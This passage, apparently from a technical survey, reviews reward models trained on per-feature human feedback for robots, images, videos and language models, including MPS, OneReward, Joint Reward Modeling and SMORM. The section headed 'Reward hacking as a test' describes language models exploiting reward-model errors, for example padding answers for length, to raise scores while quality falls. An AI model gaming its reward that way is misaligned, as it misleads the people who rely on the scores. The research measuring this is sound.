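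The second is a hint, shown before the person chooses. It identifies the feature the robot is uncertain about and includes the instruction, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." In the driving study, by contrast, passengers told the learner which feature had decided their choice.

With simulated people, the informed prior alone raised the true reward of the chosen movements by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four comparisons in one combination. When the diagnosis wrongly listed a well-taught feature as neglected, the learner discarded good information and began at a disadvantage.

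The hints worked less well in simulation. When two features were neglected, the hints made little difference to the informed prior's results. When one was neglected, the results peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. Adding the hints to the standard method eventually produced worse results than using that method alone.

This happened because the simulated people obeyed the hint completely. If the hint names laptop distance, the probability of choosing A over B becomes

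$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_0\, w\,[\phi(A) - \phi(B)]\big),$$

where $\phi$ is laptop distance, $w$ is its weight and $\beta_0$ is the level of attention. Every other feature has dropped out, so the person is in effect answering a feature-value question about two distances, which gives no information about trade-offs.

The learner also requires the squares of the weights to sum to at most 1. Suppose four features each have a true weight of 0.5. If repeated answers about the laptop push its estimated weight to 0.9, the other three can be at most 0.25 each. The laptop then counts 3.6 times as much as each of the others, when it should count the same.

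### Twelve people comparing movements

In the user study, 12 people compared simulated movements under four conditions: the informed prior alone, the hint alone, both, and neither. In each condition, they answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. As in the demonstration study, the researchers told them the four objectives, so the results show how well people can convey a given goal rather than their own.

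| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The informed prior improves the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| The hint improves the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| The hint makes questions easier to answer | Supported (p = 0.002) |
| The hint makes the purpose of questions clearer | Supported (p = 0.026) |
| The hint helps people express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported (p = 0.113) |
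| People prefer having the hint | Not supported (p = 0.231) |

The prior and the hint each helped by a similar amount alone, and using both helped more than their separate effects would predict. Average workload was about 17 out of 100 with the hint and 25 without it.

The benefit of the hint without the informed prior is surprising, since the simulations suggested the opposite. Real people may not have ignored the other features as the simulated people did, in which case their answers still contained some information about trade-offs. They may also have compared more accurately when they had one feature to look at, which the model leaves out. Ten comparisons may also have been too few for the later decline to appear.

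Comparisons were also less tiring than demonstrations. Participants rated their physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, against 31.7 for the people who had guided the real arm. Overall workload was rated lower too, at 17.4 against 24.2, but the difference was not significant and came mostly from physical demand.

### A feature question or an explained comparison

A hint and a feature question both direct attention to one feature, but the feature question is clearer to answer. Someone asked in which state the robot better respects the laptop knows to ignore a spilled coffee. Asking which movement they prefer, while also telling them to focus on the laptop, gives them two instructions that can conflict. One participant in the comparison study wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help.

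The learner has no way to detect which instruction the person followed. Suppose movement A stays further from the laptop but tips the cup, and the person picks B to avoid a spill. If the learner treats the answer as based only on the laptop, it will count this as evidence that the person wants the robot close to the laptop. If it started with equal probability on weights of 1 and −1 for laptop distance, and the movements differ by one unit, the answer raises the probability of the wrong sign from 50% to 73% (with $\beta_0 = 1$). The method does nothing to avoid such pairs, because its rule for choosing questions ignores how much the two movements differ on the features the model has dropped.

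A feature question avoids this confusion, but trade-offs still need separate questions, which Forsey-Smerek and colleagues ask in their second stage. An explained comparison could in principle provide both kinds of information if the learner allowed for people who only partly follow the hint. Merker and colleagues suggest adding more features to the hint as the robot becomes more certain about the first, but note that changing the instructions midway might confuse people.

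None of the three studies asked the same people both kinds of question. The evidence for contextual feature queries comes from simulated choices and people's ratings of pictures, while the evidence for hints comes from people pursuing goals that the researchers had given them. Hints have better support from real users when a single feature has been poorly taught and the robot can ask only about ten questions. If a feature's importance changes with the context, only contextual feature queries address the problem, because the reward in both 2026 studies gives every feature one fixed weight.

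## Image pairs judged on beauty, detail, prompt match and overall quality

Image-generation researchers have collected per-dimension comparisons on a far larger scale than the robot studies. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gathered labels for 918,315 pairs of generated images, covering aesthetics, detail quality, semantic alignment (how well the image matches the user's text prompt) and overall quality. They trained one reward model, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), on all four. The first three labels each compare the images on a single dimension, so only the overall label shows how people trade the qualities off.

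### Ratings turned into choices

Nine generators produced 607,541 images from 66,389 prompts. Both images in a pair share a prompt. In 80% of pairs they come from different generators, and in the rest they come from the same generator with different settings.

The annotators scored each image from 1 to 5 on each dimension and overall, rather than picking a winner. The researchers then converted each pair of scores into a win, a loss or a tie. A 5 against a 1 therefore counts the same as a 3 against a 2, and two images that both get a 4 count as a tie even if the annotator could see a difference.

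Three annotators scored each pair, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the results. They don't specify whether they averaged before or after comparing the two images, and the order can change the label. Suppose two annotators give the images 4 and 3, and a third gives them 2 and 5. The average scores are 3.33 and 3.67, so the second image wins, although two of the three annotators preferred the first.

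### One network with a mask over the prompt

MPS scores an image in five steps:

1. CLIP, an existing network that relates pictures to text, turns the parts of the image and the words of the prompt into lists of numbers.
2. A fixed list of words represents the chosen dimension. The list for aesthetics includes "light" and "color", the one for detail includes "face" and "hands", and the one for alignment includes "quantity" and "position". The overall list combines all three.
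3. The network estimates how relevant each word of the prompt is to that list, and masks the words that fall below a threshold.
4. A cross-attention layer, which lets each part of the image draw on particular words, combines the image with the words that remain.
5. The network compares the result with a summary of the whole prompt to produce the score.

In one of the researchers' examples, the mask for aesthetics focuses on words such as "pink" and "bright", and the mask for alignment on "pink suit" and "background".

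In the published formulas, the dimension affects the score only through the mask. If the masks for two dimensions select the same words from a short prompt such as "a dog", MPS gives an image the same score on both dimensions. It then can't rank one picture of a dog higher on beauty and another higher on detail.

Write $S_c(A)$ for the score of image A on dimension $c$, with "overall" as one of the four values of $c$. The loss for a pair is

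$$L = \sum_c \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} p_{i,c}\,\big(\log p_{i,c} - \log \hat p_{i,c}\big), \qquad \hat p_{A,c} = \sigma\big(S_c(A) - S_c(B)\big),$$

where $\hat p_{B,c} = 1 - \hat p_{A,c}$. The label $p_{i,c}$ is 1 for the winner, 0 for the loser and ½ for each image in a tie. For a win, this is the usual Bradley–Terry error. For a tie, it is the half-win, half-loss error minus a constant.

The loss has four equally weighted terms, one for each label, and none of them links the overall score to the other three. MPS therefore doesn't assume that the overall score is a weighted sum of the others, but it also gives no weights to show how much beauty or detail contributes to it.

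### Accuracy against earlier scorers

The table shows how often each scorer picked the right image in 10,000 test pairs.

| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| Aesthetic Score | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| ImageReward | 67.5% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| HPS v2 | 65.5% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 62.1% |
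| MPS | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

Every earlier scorer gives an image a single score, which the researchers used for all four columns. CLIP score, which measures the match between image and text, and Aesthetic Score, which measures beauty, nearly match MPS in their own columns. MPS's large gain is on detail, which none of the others learned to judge separately. The row for HPS v2 may be wrong, because it is within 0.01 points of the row for its predecessor, HPS, in every column, although the two scorers differ by ten points on another test.

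MPS also had the advantage of training on pairs from the same dataset. On two outside tests of overall preference, its lead over HPS v2 was smaller, at 67.5% to 65.7% and 83.5% to 83.3%. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) later tested MPS on 500 pairs that all came from one generator. MPS picked the preferred image 50.7% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 57.6% for PickScore and 59.5% for their own model. Two images from the same generator probably differ less, which would make these pairs harder for every scorer.

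### Did the extra labels improve the overall prediction?

MPS beats PickScore by 4.7 points on overall choices, but the two models differ in data, architecture and labels. Zhang and colleagues trained several versions on the new dataset, which helps separate the effects of these differences.

| Version trained on the new dataset | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore's architecture | 70.65% | 71.05% | 70.81% | 57.46% |
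| With cross-attention | 74.11% | 71.83% | 73.02% | 58.79% |
| With cross-attention and mask (MPS) | 74.24% | 83.86% | 83.87% | 85.18% |
| Separate MPS model for each kind of label | 73.51% | 80.54% | 79.68% | 76.81% |

Retraining PickScore's architecture on the new pairs accounts for 1.1 of the 4.7 points, and cross-attention for another 3.5. The mask adds 0.1.

The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the labels. The two models have the same architecture, but the separate model for overall choices learned only from overall labels, while MPS learned from all four kinds. MPS was 0.73 percentage points more accurate on overall choices. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance differences in training could explain a gap of this size.

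The second row is another reason for caution. This version has no mask, so it gives each image the same score for every purpose, yet it predicted overall choices better than the separate MPS model did. If it also learned from overall labels alone, which the researchers don't specify, adding the mask and the three other kinds of label raised overall accuracy by only 0.13 points. The per-dimension labels may therefore have helped a little, but most of the improvement came from something else.

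Joint training helped the individual dimensions much more, raising accuracy by 3.3 points on aesthetics, 4.2 on alignment and 8.4 on detail. These gains are useful to someone who wants to know what is wrong with an image. If the goal is only to predict the overall choice, a fair comparison would spend the same annotation time on more overall labels, which the researchers didn't try.

### Why dimensions that rise and fall together add little

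The easier it is to predict which image is more detailed from which is more beautiful, the less information a separate detail label adds. If each image is equally likely to win on either dimension, the second label adds up to 1 bit when it agrees with the first half the time, 0.47 bits when it agrees 90% of the time, and nothing when it always agrees. A redundant label can still help average out an annotator's mistakes, but asking another person the original question would also do this.

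Correlation also makes trade-offs harder to learn, as it did when every green mushroom was light. In linear regression, the number of observations needed to estimate two weights is multiplied by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. If differences in beauty and detail have a correlation of 0.5 across pairs, learning how much each one matters takes about 1.3 times as many comparisons as with no correlation, and at 0.9 it takes about 5.3 times as many.

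Ratings of some visual qualities are correlated. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers judged image pairs on six attributes and overall. The overall judgement was strongly correlated with every attribute except whether the requested objects appeared. That attribute was strongly correlated with whether the objects were in the right places. In *FineVQ* (2024), which covers videos uploaded by users, ratings for blur and for visual artifacts were strongly correlated, while ratings of quality over time were less correlated with the others.

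Part of the correlation may arise because annotators who like an image score it highly on everything, particularly when one person gives all the scores. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that the attributes were much less correlated in GPT-4o's judgements than in people's. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because GPT-4o also often disagreed with people about individual attributes.

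However, redundancy between the labels doesn't seem to explain the small gain in MPS. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their labels agree, but their accuracy figures put an upper limit on it. CLIP score, which gives each image a single score, was right on 82.7% of alignment labels and 63.7% of overall labels. If both figures cover the same pairs, the two labels must differ on at least 19% of them. By the same reasoning, the aesthetics and overall labels differ on at least 20%.

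The per-dimension labels therefore contained new information, but little of it improved the prediction of overall choices. A label improves that prediction only if it contains information that affects overall choices and that the reward model hasn't already learned from the overall labels. The training set had almost 900,000 overall labels, so the model may have had little left to learn. In the mushroom simulations, feature answers helped most when there were few pairs, so per-dimension labels might help more with a smaller image dataset.

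### Ratings and comparisons from the same annotators

Because Zhang and colleagues derived their comparisons from ratings, they couldn't test which of the two works better. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected both for *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. Annotators compared 182,000 pairs of generated videos on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, and also rated each video from 1 to 5 on the same three dimensions. The researchers trained the same network on either the comparisons or the ratings and tested each version on new comparisons, with overall preference judged separately. The table leaves out pairs that people called ties.

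| Training | Overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 70.2% | 73.6% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| Comparisons | 72.6% | 77.1% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Comparisons, with a model of ties | 73.4% | 76.3% | 72.4% | 72.1% |

Comparisons did better in every column, with the largest gain on motion. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators could often see a difference between two videos they had rated the same. The method behind MPS turns these pairs into ties. The test favours comparisons somewhat, since its labels are also comparisons.

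On a second measure that counted ties, ordinary Bradley–Terry training scored lower than training on ratings for both visual quality (52.3% against 54.2%) and motion (59.4% against 61.2%). Using Rao and Kupper's model of ties raised the Bradley–Terry results to 60.5% and 64.6%. Liu and colleagues set the model's tie parameter to 5, which gives two videos with equal scores a two-in-three chance of a tie.

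They also found that the same video could receive different visual-quality scores when paired with different prompts. To prevent this, they had the network produce its visual and motion scores before it reached the prompt. This raised motion accuracy to 74.7% but slightly lowered visual-quality accuracy, to 75.7%.

A video's labels can be reliable on one dimension and unreliable on another. Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026), in *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, trained a video reward model on ratings of five dimensions and looked for videos whose labels had an unusually strong effect on training, a possible sign of error. Removing the most suspicious videos on each dimension raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.683 to 0.696. Choosing which videos to remove with a single measure for all five dimensions lowered it to 0.678.

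Developers can also limit each comparison to one dimension. In *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (2026), annotators rated every video on three dimensions but compared each pair of videos on only one.

### From separate dimensions to one reward

Training a generator usually requires a single score. Liu and colleagues had no overall labels in their training data, so they put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them. The average matched people's overall choices 73.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues chose the equal weights themselves and didn't compare the average with a model trained on overall choices.

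The choice of weights can change the result a great deal. When Liu and colleagues steered a video generator with the text-alignment score alone, the new videos beat the originals on alignment 70% of the time. When they split the weight between visual and motion quality, the new videos won on visual quality 86% of the time and on motion quality 93%, but on alignment only 27%. The reward model also judged the videos, so these figures don't measure human satisfaction.

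Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneReward*, also collected no overall labels for their image-editing reward model. For each dimension, annotators picked the best and worst of four images, so one image could be the best on alignment and the worst on consistency with its surroundings. The reward model takes two images and a question that names the dimension, and the reward is its probability of answering "yes, the first is better". On new pairs, it was right 80% to 84% of the time on alignment and 71% to 72% on aesthetics. These pairs are probably easier than random ones because each pairs the best image with the worst. To train the image editor, Gong and colleagues again averaged the dimensions.

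Xu and colleagues instead learned the weights from overall choices. Annotators answered yes-or-no questions about single images, 61 in all, and a network learned to answer them. The reward is additive:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{61} w_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ is yes. Logistic regression on 44,000 overall choices sets the weights $w_i$. More questions gave better predictions, but removing those with the smallest weights cost little accuracy, as one would expect if many of the answers overlap. This model scored 81.7% on one of the outside tests where MPS scored 83.5%. A version for video did much better than its rivals on six-second clips, at 72.1% against 62.5% for the next best.

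Xu and colleagues also used the separate dimensions to choose training pairs for a video generator, which they again scored with their own reward model. When they selected pairs by total reward, the generator's alignment score fell from 1.733 to 1.697. When they kept only pairs in which one video was at least as good as the other on every dimension, the score rose to 1.766.

### Adding written critiques to the ranking loss

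A critique can cover several qualities at once and explain how they apply to a particular image. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model for image editing on human preferences and written critiques together. The preferences come from *EditReward* (2025), whose reward model scores two dimensions separately. The new loss has the same form as the one in the mushroom study:

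$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{language}}.$$

$L_{\text{rank}}$ is a Bradley–Terry error that treats each score as uncertain, and $L_{\text{language}}$ is the error in predicting the critique word by word. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.7, but the printed formula sums the errors over all the words, so a long critique can account for much more than 70% of the loss. After training, the model produces scores without writing any text.

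GPT-5 wrote the critiques for 200,000 training examples. It was shown the score each edit had received and told to justify it, so its explanation may differ from the annotator's reason. Yang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by changing the text while keeping the same images and preferences.

| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Neutral captions | 82.3% | 67.1% |
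| Critiques attached to the wrong images | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Critiques that justify the score | 85.1% | 69.3% |

Captions that only described the images provided about half the gain on both benchmarks. Critiques written without the human score provided about three-quarters or more. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to describe and assess images in words, and little from explaining a particular human judgement. GPT-5 scored only 75.5% and 61.9% when it judged the edits itself, so the reward model wasn't simply copying a better judge.

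The result was not very sensitive to $\alpha$. Every value from 0.3 to 0.9 beat training without text on both benchmarks, and MMRB2 accuracy was highest, at 70.9%, with $\alpha = 0.9$.

Adding critiques to the reward model's training also led to better image edits. Yang and colleagues trained an image editor with each reward model and measured the change on two editing benchmarks. The editor gained 0.82 and 0.23 points with the reward model trained only on preferences, and 1.00 and 0.50 points with the one also trained on critiques. Three further training runs with the second reward model gave average gains of 0.95 and 0.48 points.

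## Language models trained on overall choices and feature ratings

A person can rate the clarity of a long answer without reading a second one, and several large datasets of judgements on text consist of such ratings. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model called SMORM (Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model) on both feature ratings and overall choices between answers. Its loss has two parts, like the one in the mushroom study. But its feature labels are ratings rather than comparisons, so its results provide little evidence about feature-value comparisons.

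### Two heads on one network

SMORM is a language model in which two small output layers, called heads, replace the layer that predicts the next word. The rest of the network turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a list of numbers, $f(x,y)$. The choice head multiplies these numbers by weights $w_S$ to give an overall score. The ratings head multiplies the same numbers by other weights, $W_M$, to predict one rating per feature. The loss is

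$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{choices}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top f(x,y_c) - w_S^\top f(x,y_r)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\Big[\big\lVert W_M^\top f(x,y) - \mathbf{r}\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\mathbf{r}$ the list of ratings. The choices and the ratings can cover different prompts and answers, so a developer can add an existing set of ratings to a separate set of choices.

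After training, the reward can come from the choice head, the average of the predicted ratings, or both. Zhang and colleagues give the two error terms equal weight. When they varied the weight on the ratings from 0.01 to 10, both heads beat their separately trained counterparts, except that the ratings head fell slightly short at 0.01 and the choice head did at 10.

The models were trained on two main combinations of data. The larger one has 400,000 choices from a collection called Unified-Feedback and 240,000 answers that GPT models rated for *UltraFeedback* (2023). The smaller one has 40,000 choices and 20,000 answers from HelpSteer2, which people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

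### What changes when people rate instead of comparing

A rating places an answer on a scale, whereas a comparison only ranks it against another answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 usually gave scores within that range. Their best Bradley–Terry model, which was trained on comparisons, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 to the answers in a benchmark. A developer can use the first model to discard every answer that scores below 3, but the second model's scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

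Squared error depends on how close predictions are to the ratings, so predictions that put two answers in the wrong order can have a lower error than predictions that put them in the right order. Suppose two answers have ratings of 4 and 3. Predictions of 2.9 and 3.1 reverse their order but have a total squared error of 1.22, while predictions of 5.5 and 4.5 preserve it and have a total squared error of 4.5.

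Annotators can also prefer one of two answers that they rate equally. In the study by Wang and colleagues, annotators rated both answers in a pair and then compared them. When the two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

A rating, like a per-dimension comparison, doesn't measure whether people want more of a feature. When SMORM averages its five predicted ratings, a point of verbosity adds as much reward as a point of correctness. Padding that adds two points of verbosity and removes one point of helpfulness therefore raises an answer's reward.

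### How ratings can affect the choice head

The two heads have separate weights, so training on the ratings can affect the choice head only by changing the shared layers.

Suppose the shared layers carry a strong signal for length, which differs by 1 between a short answer and a long one, and a faint signal for accuracy, which differs by 0.2 between a wrong answer and a right one. In every training pair, the chosen answer is both longer and right. If the choice head starts with zero weights, its first training step raises each weight in proportion to the difference in that signal. Length then contributes 25 times as much as accuracy to the gap in score, so a long wrong answer scores higher than a short right one.

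Training on correctness ratings could strengthen the accuracy signal to 1. The same step would then give length and accuracy equal influence, so the long wrong answer would tie with the short right one. The ratings make accuracy easier to learn, but, as in Hwang and colleagues' cube experiment, nothing in the loss prevents the overall score from using the wrong feature.

### A floor under the average rating

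Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about SMORM. According to the first, an answer with a high overall score can't have a very low average predicted rating. If $r_s$ is the overall score and $r_m$ the average of the predicted ratings, then

$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

for constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ that depend on the data and the network.

The most important assumption is that average ratings correlate positively with overall preference, which in the proof means that the ratings head gives chosen answers a higher average rating than rejected ones. The constant $c$ is the average of this gap divided by the average gap in overall score. The theorem also assumes that the numbers in $f$ are bounded, that the data vary in every direction that $f$ can represent, and that both heads have reached their best fit. The proof replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error so that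 the best fit is easy to write down.

Suppose chosen answers lead by 0.3 on the average rating and by 0.6 on the overall score, so $c$ is 0.5, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. An answer with an overall score of 3 then has an average rating of at least 0.5, and one with a score of 2 has an average rating of at least 0. Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice head can therefore guide the ratings head. But the answer with the lower overall score could still have the higher average rating, for instance 1.9 against 0.6. The proof also implies that the average rating is at most $c\,r_s + \varepsilon$, so the two heads are certain to rank two answers in the same order only when the overall scores differ by more than $2\varepsilon/c$, which is 4 here.

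The proof treats the shared layers as fixed, so the same bound would hold for two heads fitted separately to one frozen network. The bound therefore doesn't explain what joint training adds.

The correlation assumption is reasonable for features such as helpfulness and correctness. It concerns the average, so it can still hold if people dislike a few features, but it would fail if most of the ratings measured faults, such as toxicity or rudeness. Whether it holds can also depend on which answers people compare. Zhang and colleagues used RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers, to measure how far the better answer's predicted ratings exceeded the worse answer's. The table shows the sum of the normalised differences over the five HelpSteer2 features.

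| RM-Bench pairs | Trained on ratings only | Trained on ratings and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the better answer is more detailed | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| Normal: both answers have the same style | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| Hard: the better answer is more concise | −0.21 | 1.00 |

On the hard pairs, the model trained only on ratings gave the worse answers higher total ratings, largely because those answers scored higher on complexity. The model trained on choices as well gave the better answers higher total ratings.

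Joint training may also have changed what the ratings mean. The jointly trained model scored the better answer 0.33 higher on verbosity than the worse answer in hard pairs, where the better answer is more concise, and 0.30 lower in easy pairs, where it is more detailed. Unless the normalisation reversed the sign, the model gave concise answers higher verbosity scores. A developer who wants to use the individual ratings as explanations would need to check them against new human ratings.

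### More labels, less error

By the second theorem, joint training with enough data gives each head a smaller squared error than training it alone. Every label carries information about the parameters of the shared layers, and more information makes the estimates less variable. The proof uses Fisher information, which adds up across independent labels. If the choices alone give an estimate of a parameter with a variance of 0.04, they carry 25 units of information. Ratings that add 15 units would reduce the variance to 1/40, or 0.025.

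A lemma relates squared error to predicted choice probabilities. The logistic curve has a maximum slope of one quarter, so an error of 0.4 in the gap between two scores changes the predicted probability of a choice by at most 0.1.

The theorem assumes that a single setting of the shared layers is right for both kinds of label. In a small network, the best layers for predicting ratings may differ from the best layers for predicting choices, and joint training then has to compromise between them. The theorem also compares SMORM with models trained on fewer labels. Extra choices would add information too, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer ratings to the same amount of additional choice data.

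Whether the correlation is positive matters less here than in the first theorem. The proof squares the overlap between what the two heads learn, so a strong negative correlation would help as much as an equally strong positive one. For example, toxicity ratings could improve the shared layers even though people prefer less toxic outputs.

### Accuracy with and without ratings

Zhang and colleagues built the reward models on two small language models, Mistral-7B and Google's gemma-2B. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, the collection of answer pairs also used to test Crome. In every row of the results, the best competing model is a version of GRM, which learns from choices but also trains the network to keep generating text.

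| Language model and number of choices | Choices only | Best rival | SMORM's choice head | Ratings only | SMORM's ratings head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 71.5% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| gemma-2B, 40,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B, 400,000 | 76.3% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Mistral-7B, 40,000 | 68.5% | 76.4% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 79.9% |

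With gemma-2B, the choice head scored 4.6 points higher than the plain baseline in the larger setup and 6.8 points higher in the smaller one, but it beat the best rival by only 1.3 and 1.5 points. With Mistral-7B, it beat the best rival by 0.3 and 1.4 points. SMORM was also the only method in these comparisons to use both datasets, since its rivals were trained without ratings and the ratings-only model without choices.

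The ratings head improved most, from 66.0% to 79.9% with Mistral-7B and the smaller dataset. This is useful to a developer who has few ratings and many choices. The 66.0% baseline is weak, though, because training on the 40,000 choices alone gave 68.5%.

Part of the improvement seems largely unrelated to the rated features. In the smaller gemma-2B setup, more than half of the choice head's gain came from safety questions, on which accuracy rose from 66.2% to 81.1%, although none of the five HelpSteer2 features measures safety. On the harder chat questions, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 44.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

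In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same data for ratings and choices. They derived each choice from the ratings by preferring the answer with the higher total, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on both. The ratings head was 56.8% accurate with HelpSteer2, up from 51.3% when trained on ratings alone, and 56.3% accurate with UltraFeedback, up from 50.0%. Adding a ranking loss can therefore help without any new judgements. But the models trained on ratings alone were no better than guessing, so the result may not apply to stronger reward models.

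Zhang and colleagues also report that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM scored 89.0%, compared with 88.8% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings. For this test, they trained another small network on the choices to weight the ratings, instead of averaging them equally.

### Reward hacking as a test

A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs of answers may not reveal reward hacking, in which a language model finds answers that the reward model overrates, so the score rises while the quality falls. Feature ratings might make reward hacking harder, since padding an answer can raise an overall score that favors length without making the answer more correct.

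Zhang and colleagues ran two tests. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. They varied *n* from 1 to 405. In the other test, they used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. A separate 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model then scored the answers in place of human judges. If the reward model's score rises while the gold score falls, the language model has exploited an error in the reward model.

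In the harder version of the tests, the prompts came from a different collection than the reward model's training data. The table shows how the gold score changed with gemma-2B.

| Reward model | Best-of-*n* | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | Fell | Rose |
| ODIN, which scores quality and length separately | Rose modestly | Fell |
| Average of separate choice and ratings models | Rose, but less than the plain choice model | Rose steadily |
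| SMORM | Rose most | Rose most |

Averaging the scores of two separately trained models did worse than the plain baseline in best-of-*n* sampling, even though the average used more data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weak ratings model, which made the combined score worse. Training one network on both kinds of label avoided the problem, as it did in the control tasks that Baur and colleagues studied.

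SMORM's choice head did about as well alone as when averaged with the ratings head. The protection must therefore come mainly from how training on the ratings changed the shared layers. It doesn't seem to come from checking each answer against several ratings during scoring, which was the original intuition.

When the prompts came from the same collection as the training data, PPO with the plain baseline raised the gold score and then lowered it, while PPO with SMORM kept raising it. With Mistral-7B and unfamiliar prompts, neither the baseline nor GRM showed clear reward hacking, but SMORM still did better.

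Zhang and colleagues show these results as curves, without numerical gains. They give figures for a further test, in which GPT-4o compared answers from the trained language models. In the smaller setup, GPT-4o chose the model trained with SMORM over the one trained with the plain baseline 75.7% of the time, and over the one trained with GRM 69.5% of the time. No people judged the answers, so these tests measure agreement with other AI models.

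To explain the hacking, the researchers scored the answers on the five features. Training with the baseline raised only the complexity and verbosity scores, while training with SMORM raised all five. But the scores came from SMORM's ratings head, which shares most of its network with the choice head that guided the training, so an error in the shared layers could raise both heads' scores. Independent human ratings would be much better evidence that the answers improved on every feature.

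The tests also don't separate the effect of feature ratings from the effect of adding any second set of labels. A control model trained on the same answers with only their helpfulness ratings could have checked this. If it resisted hacking equally well, the other four features would have added nothing to that resistance.

### Ratings and choices for the same answers

Wang and colleagues included a version of that control, but they measured only accuracy on RewardBench, not reward hacking. Three to five annotators rated both answers in each pair on the five features, chose the better answer, rated how much better it was from "slightly better" to "much better", and wrote down their reason. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no overall preference, which left 7,118 pairs. They trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

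| Training | All of RewardBench | Harder chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on all five features | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Choices | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| Written reasons and choices | 88.1% | 82.2% |

The weighted version multiplies the Bradley–Terry error by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so a "much better" judgment counts three times as much as the weakest preference. It did about as well as training on ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than using all the information in them.

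Training on ratings first and choices second gave the best result in the table, which supports the idea that the two are complementary. The ratings in that combination covered only helpfulness, which is close to an overall judgement, so the gain didn't come from feature-level detail. Differences in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of people's preferences. Adding the other four features lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 points and raised accuracy on the harder chat questions by 1.3, but differences this small could be due to chance.

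Models trained on written reasons did worse than models trained on any of the scores. The model had to write an explanation and then name the better answer, which is harder than producing a number. Even within this format, accuracy was higher, at 90.0%, when the model learned only to name the better answer without explaining why. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn why an answer is better more effectively by inferring it implicitly than by training on people's free-form explanations. They caution that more structured reasons or a larger dataset might change the result.

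### Separating features from data volume

Rated datasets are often larger than comparison datasets or come from different sources, so the effect of the ratings is hard to separate from the effects of size and source. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the role of size directly in *Diffusion Reward Models*. They froze the main network of FsfairX, an existing reward model, and added a small diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a reward. Repeating this 32 times gives a spread of possible rewards for each answer.

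The spread can represent disagreement between annotators, which is lost when a model is trained to predict a single rating with squared error. If half the annotators rate an answer 0 and half rate it 4, a prediction of 2 minimizes the squared error, even though nobody gave that rating. In a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps individual ratings, annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of the answers.

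The researchers trained one version of the model on 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 features, though most examples had only some of the ratings. They trained another on 273,000 choices. They then cut the rated data in half to bring the two datasets closer in size. The table shows averages over six benchmark scores.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 569,000 rated examples | 66.2 |
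| 284,000 rated examples | 65.1 |
| 273,000 choices | 65.8 |

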